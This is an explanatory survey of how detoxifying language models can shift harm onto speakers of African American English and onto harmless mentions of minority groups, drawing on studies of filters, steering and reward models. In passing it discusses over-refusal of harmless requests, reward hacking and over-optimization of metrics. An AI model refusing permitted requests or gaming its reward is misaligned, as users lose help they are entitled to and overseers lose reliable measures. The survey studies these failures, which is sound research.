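# Why reducing measured harm in language models can move harm elsewhere: causes and remedies

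## What it means for harm to be displaced

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what precedes it, and writes by repeating that prediction. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of writing from the internet, including insults, slurs and threats, so the models can produce these too. Detoxification means changing a model, or the way it selects its words, to make its output less toxic. To measure whether a change has worked, developers usually use a toxicity classifier, a second model that estimates the probability that people would call a text toxic. They treat the share of outputs that the classifier flags as a harm metric, a number that stands for how much harm the language model does.

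A model's measured harm can fall while the model gets worse for some of its users. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by several methods. The detoxified versions wrote less toxic text, but they also became much worse at predicting harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Under one method, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English (the researchers' term for the variety they compared with Black Americans' English) and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Someone who wants such a model to continue an ordinary sentence about a gay brother will probably get a worse continuation, which the harm metric will not detect because it measures only toxicity.

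Much of the evidence on this subject comes as perplexity or as its close relative, loss per token. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Take a text of n tokens that somebody has already written, and let pᵢ be the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. Then

loss per token = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ), and perplexity = e^(loss per token).

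A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. When perplexity rises by a factor of 4.3, the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token falls to less than a quarter of what it was.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) proves an upper limit on how much loss can rise when developers filter a model's finished outputs. Suppose a classifier rejects texts it scores as toxic but lets each one through with some tiny probability ε. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token then rises by at most −(ln ε)/n. If ε is one in a hundred million and the text has 100 tokens, the limit is 0.18, even if the classifier rejects every text about female actors. A small rise in loss is therefore poor evidence that filtering did no harm, although a large rise is good evidence that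 it did.

### A definition

A change to a language model displaces harm when it lowers the harm metric, M, and raises at least one of the separate harms the model can do, H₁ to Hₙ, compared with the same model before the change. Each H is one form of harm to one group, such as insults aimed at women or poor answers to people who write in African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. If the change comes before training, as when developers filter the training data, the comparison is with a model trained the same way on unfiltered data.

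Harm can be displaced without total harm going up. A model that produces ten thousand fewer insults and refuses a hundred more harmless questions may well be an improvement, but the change still counts as displacing harm if it leaves somebody worse off.

This rules out two similar situations, one where nobody addressed the harm and one where the harm already existed but nobody had looked for it. Welbl and colleagues' measure of toxicity covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that might drive someone out of a discussion, and they point out that it misses stereotypes that show up only across many outputs. A filter against rudeness that leaves those stereotypes unchanged is incomplete, but it hasn't displaced any harm. Welbl and colleagues could tell old gaps from new ones because they measured both the filtered and the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia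 sentences about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, and filtering opened a gap to the women's disadvantage. For AAE, the unfiltered model already had a gap, with a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets against 4.77 on White-Aligned ones, probably because AAE made up only 0.07% of the training documents. Filtering widened that gap, and only the widening counts as displaced harm.

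Such twins are rare for released models, because companies seldom publish a version without the safety training. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) asked whether safety training reduces helpfulness more for speakers of some languages than others. They gave models harmless questions that sound sensitive and recorded how often a language model judged the answer from the version without safety training to be more helpful. For released models, they made that version themselves by removing the internal direction that produces refusals. Users of languages other than English mostly lost more helpfulness than English users did.

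For a more controlled comparison, Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One version then received 20,000 more ordinary instructions, and the other received 20,000 English safety examples. The judge preferred the version without safety data 57.9% of the time in English and 41.6% on average in four other languages, so the safety data hurt English speakers more. This conflicts with the paper's main result but matches its finding for the released Qwen3 model, where they think the safety mechanism largely fails to engage outside English. This is only one small pair of models, but it suggests that the training recipe has a lot to do with which speakers are worse off.

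Whether harm counts as displaced also depends on how finely one divides the harms. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reduce gender bias, then tested them on multiple-choice questions about gender and other attributes, such as age, religion and physical appearance. Average accuracy rose on every attribute. But half of the questions are ambiguous, meaning the text does not contain the answer and the right choice is "not answerable" or an equivalent. On the ambiguous questions about physical appearance, accuracy fell significantly in all three models, which an average over both kinds of question hides. The test counts any other choice as wrong, whichever person it picks out, so the fall shows that the models guessed more often, but does not by itself show that the guesses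 followed stereotypes.

A side effect is also not always a displacement. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) ran 160 experiments, each targeting one of four kinds of bias, and tested all four each time. Their score combines coherence with the absence of a preference for stereotypes. It got significantly worse in 31.5% of the tests on untargeted biases and improved in some others. On the targeted bias, it improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases. Many of the runs behind the 31.5% may therefore have worsened the score on an untargeted bias without clearly improving it on the targeted one, so the figure is not a rate of displacement in the sense used here.

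### From the idea of harm to the deployed model

Between somebody's idea of harm and the model that people use lie several steps, and a mistake can enter at any of them.

Measuring harm starts with deciding what counts as harm. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) lists toxicity among the theoretical constructs that people cannot observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks here: narrowing a broad concept to an explicit definition, and building instruments, such as annotation guidelines or classifiers, that apply the definition. For example, one might define text that demeans social groups by linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and have annotators count them. If the patterns leave out common slurs, the definition is at fault, and more careful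 counting will not help. An incomplete definition produces an incomplete metric, which is one of two conditions for over-optimization; the other arises later, in training.

Next, people label examples. Labels always contain errors, which matter if they don't cancel out. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) illustrate this with height in *Measurement and Fairness*. Repeated measurements with an unbiased ruler average out to the true height, but heights on dating websites don't, because men overstate theirs more often than women and by more. Errors in toxicity labels also differ by group. Xu and colleagues report that crowdworkers who do not know AAE often misjudge it as toxic, and more labels from the same workers would repeat the mistake. This stage introduces inherited errors, which are mistakes the language model picks up from the labels or from a model built from them.

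Developers then use the labels to train a toxicity classifier or a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would prefer them. Either can add its own mistakes. Much abuse targets minorities, so words like "gay" often appear in text that annotators rightly label toxic. The classifier can learn a spurious correlation between such words and toxicity, meaning a link that exists in the training data but does not hold in general. It may then flag texts that mention these words harmlessly, which are false positives.

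False positives matter more as detoxification succeeds. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are toxic, a classifier that catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will flag 90 toxic texts and 45 harmless ones, so a third of its flags are wrong. If only 10 outputs are toxic, the same classifier will flag 9 toxic texts and about 50 harmless ones. About 85% of its flags are then wrong, and pushing the metric lower mostly removes harmless text. A similar effect may explain why Welbl and colleagues found the word "gay" in 4.1% of the flagged outputs of their unfiltered model but in 30.2% of those of a strongly filtered one.

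In the fourth step the classifier or reward model shapes the language model. Developers can remove high-scoring documents before training, or steer the output as the model writes. They can also fine-tune, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as comments that nobody found toxic. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is more elaborate. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the training procedure then adjusts the language model so as to maximize

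average reward − β × (distance from the original model).

The second term holds the model near its starting point. A smaller β lets training move the model further to increase reward, so β helps set the optimization strength, or how hard developers push toward a better score. Filters have a similar setting, the toxicity score above which documents are removed. When Welbl and colleagues lowered it from 0.2 to 0.05, the share of training documents kept fell from 85% to 22%.

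The other three causes take effect during this step. The language model may learn a wrong rule from correct examples, it may lack the capacity to learn everything it is trained to do, or developers may optimize a flawed metric too heavily. Harini Suresh and John Guttag's framework for sources of harm in machine learning can include such problems. A later version, which *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) summarizes, includes "learning bias", where modeling choices widen differences in performance.

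The deployed model comes last, and people experience any harms that testing missed. Testing can easily miss them. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), Suresh and Guttag cite two face-analysis benchmarks in which darker-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images. A system could do badly on those women with almost no effect on its overall score. Having so few images of a group lets displaced harm go unnoticed, although it does not itself displace the harm.

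### Four causes and their remedies

Suppose a detoxified model handles harmless sentences containing the word "gay" badly. This could have several causes. The model may have inherited the error from labels or a classifier that treated such sentences as toxic, in which case even a model that learned perfectly from its training would make it. It may instead have learned a shortcut. If the labels were right but "gay" occurred mostly in toxic examples, the model could have learned to avoid the word instead of the abuse, a rule that works on the training data but fails on ordinary sentences. Another possible cause is limited capacity or a conflict between goals. The model may be too small to represent the difference between abuse and harmless mention along with everything else, or two training goals may conflict, so that gains on one goal reduce ability elsewhere. Finally, developers may have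 over-optimized a metric that was a decent guide at first, pushing past the point where further gains in it still meant less harm. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

Inherited error and shortcuts are the easiest pair to confuse, because a spurious correlation can produce either. They differ in which model makes the mistake first. A language model inherits an error if it learns from the scores of a classifier that already links "gay" to toxicity, and it takes a shortcut if it learns directly from correctly labeled examples and makes the link itself.

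*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The labels were not the problem, because the classifier had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. In language models, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) link over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, to a similar reliance on surface wording.

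The evidence for limited capacity as a cause is more indirect. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "safety tax" (or alignment tax), the loss of general ability that comes with safety training. A shortage of capacity could explain this loss, but so could a conflict between goals, equally well. Chand and colleagues found that reducing bias generally lowered coherence more in smaller models, which hints that size matters.

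The distinction matters because a remedy for one cause can do nothing for another. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's because it was trained on too few pictures of women. She collects more, and the detector improves. The other has a program that rates job candidates and underrates women. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes, because the program learned from unfair human ratings and the new data contains more of them.

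The right remedy for a model that wrongly flags harmless sentences containing the word "gay" depends on the cause. If the model inherited the error from its labels or from a classifier, the remedy is to relabel the data or use a better classifier. If the model learned to treat the word itself as a sign of harm, relabeling won't help, because the labels were already right. The model instead needs training examples that include many harmless sentences with the word. If the model lacks the capacity to tell harmful uses from harmless ones, a larger model should help, but a larger model trained on biased labels may simply reproduce the bias more faithfully. If the cause is over-optimization, the remedy is to optimize less strongly or to use a metric that stays reliable under stronger optimization.

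Causes can also occur together, and weakening the optimization is a poor way to tell which one is at work. Xu and colleagues attribute the failures they found to biased training data, but they also found that stronger detoxification made the failures worse under every method they tested. Weaker detoxification would therefore have reduced the damage in their models even with the biased labels left uncorrected.

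## What happened when language models were made less toxic

The main evidence that detoxification displaces harm comes from two 2021 studies, by Xu and colleagues and by Welbl and colleagues. Both built on *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which gave the field its standard test. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 English sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had language models continue the first halves. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates a text from 0 to 1.

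The test yields two scores, both based on 25 continuations per prompt. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest rating among the 25, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 is rated 0.5 or higher. Both scores reflect a model's worst output, so they can be high even if the model rarely produces toxic text. For example, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48 on harmless prompts. If every prompt carried the same risk, a single continuation would count as toxic about 2.6% of the time, since 1 − (1 − 0.026)²⁵ ≈ 0.48.

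Blocking GPT-2 from using a list of swearwords and slurs lowered that 0.48 only to 0.43, while further training on nontoxic text lowered it to 0.23. Results like these drew researchers towards methods that learn from labeled examples. Gehman and colleagues had already warned that Perspective overrates toxicity in AAE and in sentences such as "I'm a gay man". When they judged texts themselves, they agreed with Perspective on 88 of 100 human-written documents, but on only 80 of 100 texts by GPT-2.

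### Four methods on GPT-2

Xu and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to a medium-sized GPT-2. All four used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels, as training data.

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) trains the model further on comments that annotators found harmless. This is meant to make the model less likely to produce toxic language, because neural networks tend to lose abilities they are no longer trained on.

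PPLM ("plug and play language models") leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a small toxicity classifier on the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it reads. While the model writes, PPLM repeatedly shifts those numbers to lower the classifier's toxicity score.

GeDi runs a smaller language model, trained on nontoxic text, alongside the main one and combines the two models' probabilities for the next token. A setting called ω controls how much weight the smaller model gets.

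Output filtering lets the model write ten continuations of the same prompt. A toxicity classifier then picks the least toxic one.

To test dialect, the researchers used pairs of harmless tweets with the same message in AAE and in White-Aligned English, so a difference in subject matter cannot explain a difference in perplexity. Unmodified GPT-2 already had about three times the perplexity on the AAE versions. As the researchers turned up ω in GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400. Perplexity exaggerates such gaps, but the gap in loss per token was also large, growing from about 1.1 to about 6.

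The identity comparison is a little weaker because it used 1,000 harmless tweets containing words from a list, such as "lesbian", "Mexican" and "Jew", without matched versions that left the word out. Perplexity on these tweets rose 4.3-fold under PPLM, which was more than the rise on White-Aligned tweets, but the tweets' other content may explain some of that difference.

Part of the damage also came from a change in style unrelated to toxicity. The methods learned from comments on news sites, but the test used tweets. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, a model that had drifted towards the style of the comments would predict any tweet worse. This drift could also widen the dialect gap if AAE tweets resemble the comments less than White-Aligned tweets do. Xu and colleagues could have measured the effect of the drift by training GPT-2 further on a random sample of the same comments, including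 toxic ones.

Perplexity is measured on existing text, so the researchers also asked crowdworkers to judge text the models generated. The models continued the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 White-Aligned tweets, and three workers compared each detoxified continuation with one from the original GPT-2. The workers rated every method less toxic than the original, but they also rated every method except DAPT less fluent, and more than 80% of them found GeDi's continuations less on topic. Ratings on all measures of quality were worse with AAE prompts, and workers preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often as with White-Aligned prompts. In one example, GeDi continued the White-Aligned version of a tweet with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

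A hundred prompts is a small sample, and crowdworkers who don't know AAE may misjudge whether a continuation fits it, just as they misjudge its toxicity. But the ratings and the perplexities support the same conclusion, and two separate flaws would be needed to explain both results.

### Filtering what a larger model learns from

Welbl and colleagues intervened earlier, by filtering the training data. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on C4, a large collection of cleaned-up web pages. They then trained three more versions for the same number of steps, each after removing every document that Perspective rated above a certain threshold for toxicity (0.2, 0.1 or 0.05).

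| Version | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Loss on least toxic documents | Loss on most toxic documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | all | 0.44 | 0.87 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 0.28 | 0.63 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 0.20 | 0.56 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 0.17 | 0.41 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

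The last two columns divide test documents by their Perspective rating. Filtering at 0.1 barely raised the loss on text that Perspective rates as clean, and it more than halved toxicity probability on harmless prompts. The loss rose mostly on text that Perspective rates as toxic. The filter is meant to raise the loss on real abuse, but that column also includes any harmless text that Perspective wrongly rates as toxic.

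They also filtered the output with a different classifier, which checked up to four continuations and accepted the first one it rated below 0.01. This alone reduced toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 0.44 to 0.05, and adding the strictest training filter reduced it to 0.01.

The training filters made models worse at predicting text about actresses and tweets in AAE. They also raised loss unevenly across ethnic groups, most of all on text about Hispanic Americans. The unfiltered model had predicted that text better than text about European Americans (a loss of 3.46 against 3.68), so the filters did not simply enlarge an existing disadvantage. Output filtering raised loss by similar, small amounts for all groups, between 0.09 and 0.13, but this is only weakly reassuring because there is a proven limit on how far such filtering can raise loss.

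Welbl and colleagues had people re-rate outputs, with at least three raters for each. Among outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75, the raters judged far fewer to be toxic than expected from their scores, and the gap grew with the strength of detoxification. For the strongly detoxified models, most of these outputs were false positives. The estimate is rough for the model that combined all three kinds of intervention, because it produced only three outputs that scored above 0.75.

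Identity terms were common among the flagged outputs. With the strictest training filter, the figure for "gay" jumped to 30.2%. The figure for "muslim" rose less, from 3.9% to 11.7%. Some of these outputs were flagged correctly. When one of the researchers read 50 continuations, 34% were toxic, 32% looked like false positives and 34% were unclear.

### Evidence that points the other way

The same human ratings also show that detoxification worked. Average toxicity fell with every method Welbl and colleagues tried, and models with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human scores too. Raters saw hardly any change in how grammatical, comprehensible or consistent the text was, whereas Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers noticed a clear decline. But Welbl's raters judged each text on its own, while Xu's had to choose between two, which brings out small differences.

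The raters also found no clear dialect gap in toxicity. With tweets as prompts, Perspective gave the unfiltered model a toxicity probability of 0.72 for African American English (AAE) and 0.59 for White-Aligned English, and the most strictly filtered model 0.22 and 0.14. The raters put the average toxicity of the unfiltered model's continuations at 0.11 for AAE and 0.10 for White-Aligned English, and of the filtered model's at 0.02 and 0.04. With 100 samples per group and standard errors of up to 0.04, this comparison could have missed a moderate gap. Still, much of the gap in Perspective's scores probably comes from the classifier itself.

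This suggests that the filtered model does not insult AAE speakers more than others. But it still predicts their language worse, which is the displaced harm.

The filters were also unusually strict. Welbl and colleagues note that thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9 are advisable for moderating comments, and that their own filters removed many documents the classifier was only unsure about. A developer who removes only documents rated above 0.8 should expect much smaller side effects.

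### Which causes fit

Most of these results are consistent with models inheriting errors from the toxicity classifier. In Welbl and colleagues' data, Perspective gave toxicity scores above 0.5 to 27.9% of tweets in African American English (AAE) but only 15.4% of White-Aligned tweets. The tweets were not matched for content, so not all of the difference is error, but a filter that relies on these scores will still remove more AAE. The false positives containing "gay" show that Perspective also makes errors when it scores model outputs.

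Shortcuts are also consistent with the results, and DAPT shows why they are hard to separate from mislabeling. DAPT uses no classifier and trains the language model directly on comments that people labeled harmless. Whether annotators mislabeled harmless comments or identity terms occurred mostly in abuse, the model sees few harmless examples resembling the same tweets and gets worse at them.

A shortage of data or capacity could explain part of what happened to the filtered models. The model with the strictest filter had about the same overall loss as an unfiltered one less than a third its size. Comparing it with a model trained on a random 22% of the documents would have shown how much of the effect came from having less data. The figures in the table suggest that a shortage was not the only cause, since it should raise the loss by similar amounts on all text, whereas the loss rose by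 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones.

False positives increased as detoxification grew stronger, which is consistent with over-optimization. But human-rated toxicity was still falling along with the score, so these models had not passed the point where improving the score made text more toxic. If improving the score had begun to increase overall harm, it would be because the score leaves out harms such as poor handling of African American English (AAE).

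Neither study repeated a method with a less biased classifier while keeping everything else the same. That comparison would have shown how much of the damage came from the classifier's bias.

### Training-data filters since 2021

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently selected data, with toxicity filters set at Perspective thresholds from 0.3 to 0.95. Toxicity filtering again reduced toxic output, but it also made the models worse at answering questions and recognizing toxic text. Filtering out low-quality documents also left less training data, yet those models answered questions better and wrote more toxic text. The effect of filtering therefore depends on which documents are removed, and losing data does not by itself make a model worse. The study did not break its results down by dialect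 or identity.

Whom a filter affects depends heavily on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over web pages that mention named people. Perspective with a threshold of 0.8 removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of mentions for every group they compared. The list of mostly sexual words used to filter C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Some of this reflects the intended removal of sexual content, since the occupation that this list and similar filters removed most often among Western women was "pornographic actor".

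The problem is worse for dialect. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 training collections for AAE and found it in as few as 0.007% of documents. It also found that the word list reduced the number of AAE documents in C4 from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, while the whole collection shrank by about 8%. Of the 16 newer language, toxicity and quality filters it tested, 13 were more likely to remove AAE than White English. Toxicity filters are therefore only one reason why models are trained on so little AAE.

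However, the program that identified AAE was unreliable. Native speakers checked texts from every range of its confidence scores, and in each range they found recognizable AAE features in fewer than half. Many of the texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The word list also removed a good deal of text that those speakers considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to produce. Even after filtering, they judged about a quarter of the AAE texts to reinforce stereotypes. Keeping more of what the filters now remove would therefore bring back some harmful text along with the AAE.

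The pattern extends to guardrails, separate models that check a deployed system's inputs and outputs. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four training-data filters with three current guardrails. Meta's Llama-Guard flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%. The comparison covered only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so these are not rates for ordinary text. One filter, a list of racist and misogynist slurs, flagged transgender mentions less often.

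In a sample of 500 sentences, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. This is limited evidence against the guardrails, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the annotators were deciding whether to remove a text rather than whether it was toxic.

None of these three audits trained a model on the filtered text. They show that common filters still remove more text by or about some groups, but they don't measure how much worse a current model becomes for those groups as a result.

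### Newer models

Some researchers question whether developers should filter training data at all. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about a billion parameters on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then steered the models away from toxicity by shifting the models' internal activity during text generation. On prompts from Toxigen, a collection of texts about minority groups, the model trained with 10% 4chan data had a toxicity score of 49.5 out of 100 before steering, compared with 41.4 for the model trained on C4 alone. After weak steering, the scores fell to 16.3 and 36.3 respectively, while the two models had nearly the same loss on ordinary web text (2.65 and 2.63).

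The proposed explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has separate internal directions, so concepts share directions. A concept that is rare in training overlaps more with others, so steering against it disturbs them too. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, this overlap shrank as the rare feature became more common. If the same holds for toxicity, heavily filtering toxic text from training data makes later detoxification disturb other concepts more, which could displace harm. The study did not test this, because it did not measure effects on African American English (AAE) or harmless mentions of identity groups. Under strong steering, the model trained with 4chan data lost more general ability than the one trained on clean data (a loss of 3.23 against 2.88).

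Safety training in newer models does not always hurt AAE speakers. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with an uncensored version on questions in AAE. The uncensored version's accuracy was about 1% lower, and its explanations scored 11% higher for readability, meaning they were simpler. The paper presents this as stronger dialect bias, but the comparison used only AAE questions, so the uncensored version may write more plainly for everyone.

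The method also matters for speakers of languages other than English. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) found that, when continuing non-English prompts, models fine-tuned directly on example texts switched to English more often than models that learned from preferences between pairs of texts.

Newer work therefore partly supports the 2021 result, but none of these studies directly replicates it by training a current model with and without a toxicity filter and comparing the two versions' losses on AAE and on identity mentions. Outsiders can hardly do this for commercial models because most developers no longer disclose how they filter, as Stranisci and Hardmeier found in a survey of 55 technical reports.

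Old Perspective scores are also becoming less useful as a baseline. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing each change. Rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version cut the number labeled toxic by 49%, so a model tested in 2023 could look less toxic than an identical one tested in 2021. The service will close permanently on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Anyone repeating these experiments will need a new classifier, and preferably two, one to select the training data and another to grade the resulting models. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective for both, which can let a model score well because it has inherited the classifier's mistakes.

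## Errors passed on by biased classifiers and reward models

Toxicity classifiers score harmless mentions of minorities as too toxic, mainly because the words for these groups are also common in real abuse. They also score African American English (AAE) as too toxic, partly because annotators mislabel it. When developers use such a classifier to filter, steer or train a language model, the model inherits both errors, and pushing harder for a low toxicity score can make them much larger.

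### Why classifiers misjudge harmless text

At Jigsaw, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, examined a classifier that had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. It gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that share also held for the training data, Bayes' rule gives the proportion of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

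P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

The same calculation gives about 9% for "atheist", which is close to the average for all comments. By these figures, a classifier that used only the word "gay" would be right more often than not if it labelled every comment containing the word toxic. To learn better, it would need many harmless comments containing the word, but the same figures imply that the training data had only about 270.

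Slides published by Data Council, a conference organizer, list toxicity scores that this kind of imbalance produces. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, and a sentence defining a Muslim as someone who practices Islam scored 0.46.

Classifiers' bias against AAE comes partly from the labels in their training data. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", an inoffensive sentence in AAE. Perspective rated it 95% toxic, against 6% for "I saw him yesterday". The researchers examined two collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, which crowdworkers had labeled for various kinds of toxic language. They used a program to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in AAE. That probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in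 the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

A correlation does not prove that the labels are wrong. The smaller collection, for example, came from a search for tweets containing terms from a hate speech database, and that search may have picked out unusually offensive AAE tweets. So Sap and colleagues ran an experiment that varied what annotators were told. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the likely race of its author.

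Workers given no extra information answered "yes" in 42.5% of their ratings of AAE tweets, compared with 33.1% for workers shown the dialect and 30.1% for those prompted to consider race. Counting "maybe" as half a "yes", the average rating fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either prompt. When workers were also asked whether the tweets offended them personally, only the race prompt made a significant difference, lowering the average from 0.33 to 0.25.

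This is good evidence that the labels depend on context annotators normally don't have, but weaker evidence about how many labels are wrong. Three quarters of the workers described themselves as White, and some may have given lower ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Without separate ratings by AAE speakers, it is hard to say whether 0.44 is about right, still too high, or too low.

The classifiers that Sap and colleagues trained on these labels added errors of their own. The one trained on the smaller collection classified 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive White-Aligned tweets. These errors are in addition to any the annotators made, because "inoffensive" here means that the annotators had not labeled the tweet offensive. The classifier trained on the larger collection also made the opposite error, classifying tweets as harmless when annotators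 had marked them as abusive, hateful or spam. It did this for 30.5% of such tweets in White-Aligned English but only 4.2% of those in AAE. A filter based on it would remove too much harmless AAE and keep too much unwanted text in White-Aligned English.

Cleaning the data can make this worse. Before detoxifying GPT-2, Xu and colleagues dropped every comment that between 10% and 50% of its annotators had called toxic, because the annotators disagreed too much. A harmless comment that a third of its annotators misjudge is therefore dropped, while one that two thirds misjudge stays in the data labeled as toxic. The comments still labeled harmless are the ones that hardly anybody misjudges, which probably include little AAE.

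### How a small error becomes a large gap

A simple model of steering shows what happens next. Let p(x) be the probability that the original language model writes a text x, and c(x) the classifier's probability that x is nontoxic. Suppose steering multiplies p(x) by c(x) raised to a power w, the steering strength, and then divides by a constant Z so that the new probabilities add up to one:

q(x) = p(x) × c(x)^w / Z.

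For any two texts a and b, the constant cancels:

q(a) / q(b) = p(a) / p(b) × (c(a) / c(b))^w.

Suppose the original model was equally likely to write two equally harmless sentences. The classifier scores one at 0.9 but the other at only 0.6 because it contains the word "gay" or is in AAE. Since 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, steering makes the first sentence 1.5^w times as likely as the second. The table compares this with the effect on a toxic sentence that the classifier scores at 0.3.

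| Steering strength w | How many times rarer the misjudged harmless sentence becomes | How many times rarer the toxic sentence becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 27 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 243 |
| 10 | 58 | 59,049 |

Both columns are relative to the harmless sentence that scored 0.9. The classifier's error is the same in every row, and only the steering strength w changes. Stronger steering lowers the harm metric because it suppresses toxic text far more than the misjudged sentence, but by w = 10 the model hardly ever writes the misjudged sentence either.

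Methods such as GeDi and PPLM do not follow this formula exactly, so the table does not predict their results. But the formula does fit the way GeDi's dialect gap widened as its strength setting increased. A filter with a fixed threshold is more abrupt. One that requires a score of at least 0.7 keeps every text like the first sentence and removes every text like the second.

RLHF, which weighs average reward against β times the distance from the original model, leads to a similar formula. The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference between the log probabilities that the new and the original model give to the new model's texts. With that distance, the best possible solution is

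q(x) = p(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward and each prompt has its own Z. If the reward is the logarithm of c(x), this is the steering formula with w = 1/β. An error of size d in the reward for one of two equally good answers makes one of them e^(d/β) times as likely as the other. Training in practice does not reach this solution, but the formula shows which errors matter. If a reward model takes the same amount off every answer to a question in AAE, the deduction cancels and the trained model stays the same. The damage comes from ranking the answers to one question wrongly.

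### Reward models and dialect

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested for such wrong rankings in *Rejected Dialects*. They started from RewardBench, a standard test in which every prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and removed the programming questions, which left 1,843 prompts. They then used rules to rewrite the prompts and both answers in AAE, changing first the grammar and then the spelling. A reward model is accurate if it gives the better answer the higher score.

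All 17 reward models tested were less accurate on the African American English (AAE) versions than on the mainstream English ones. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the question was in mainstream English, but scored the answer "1234" higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

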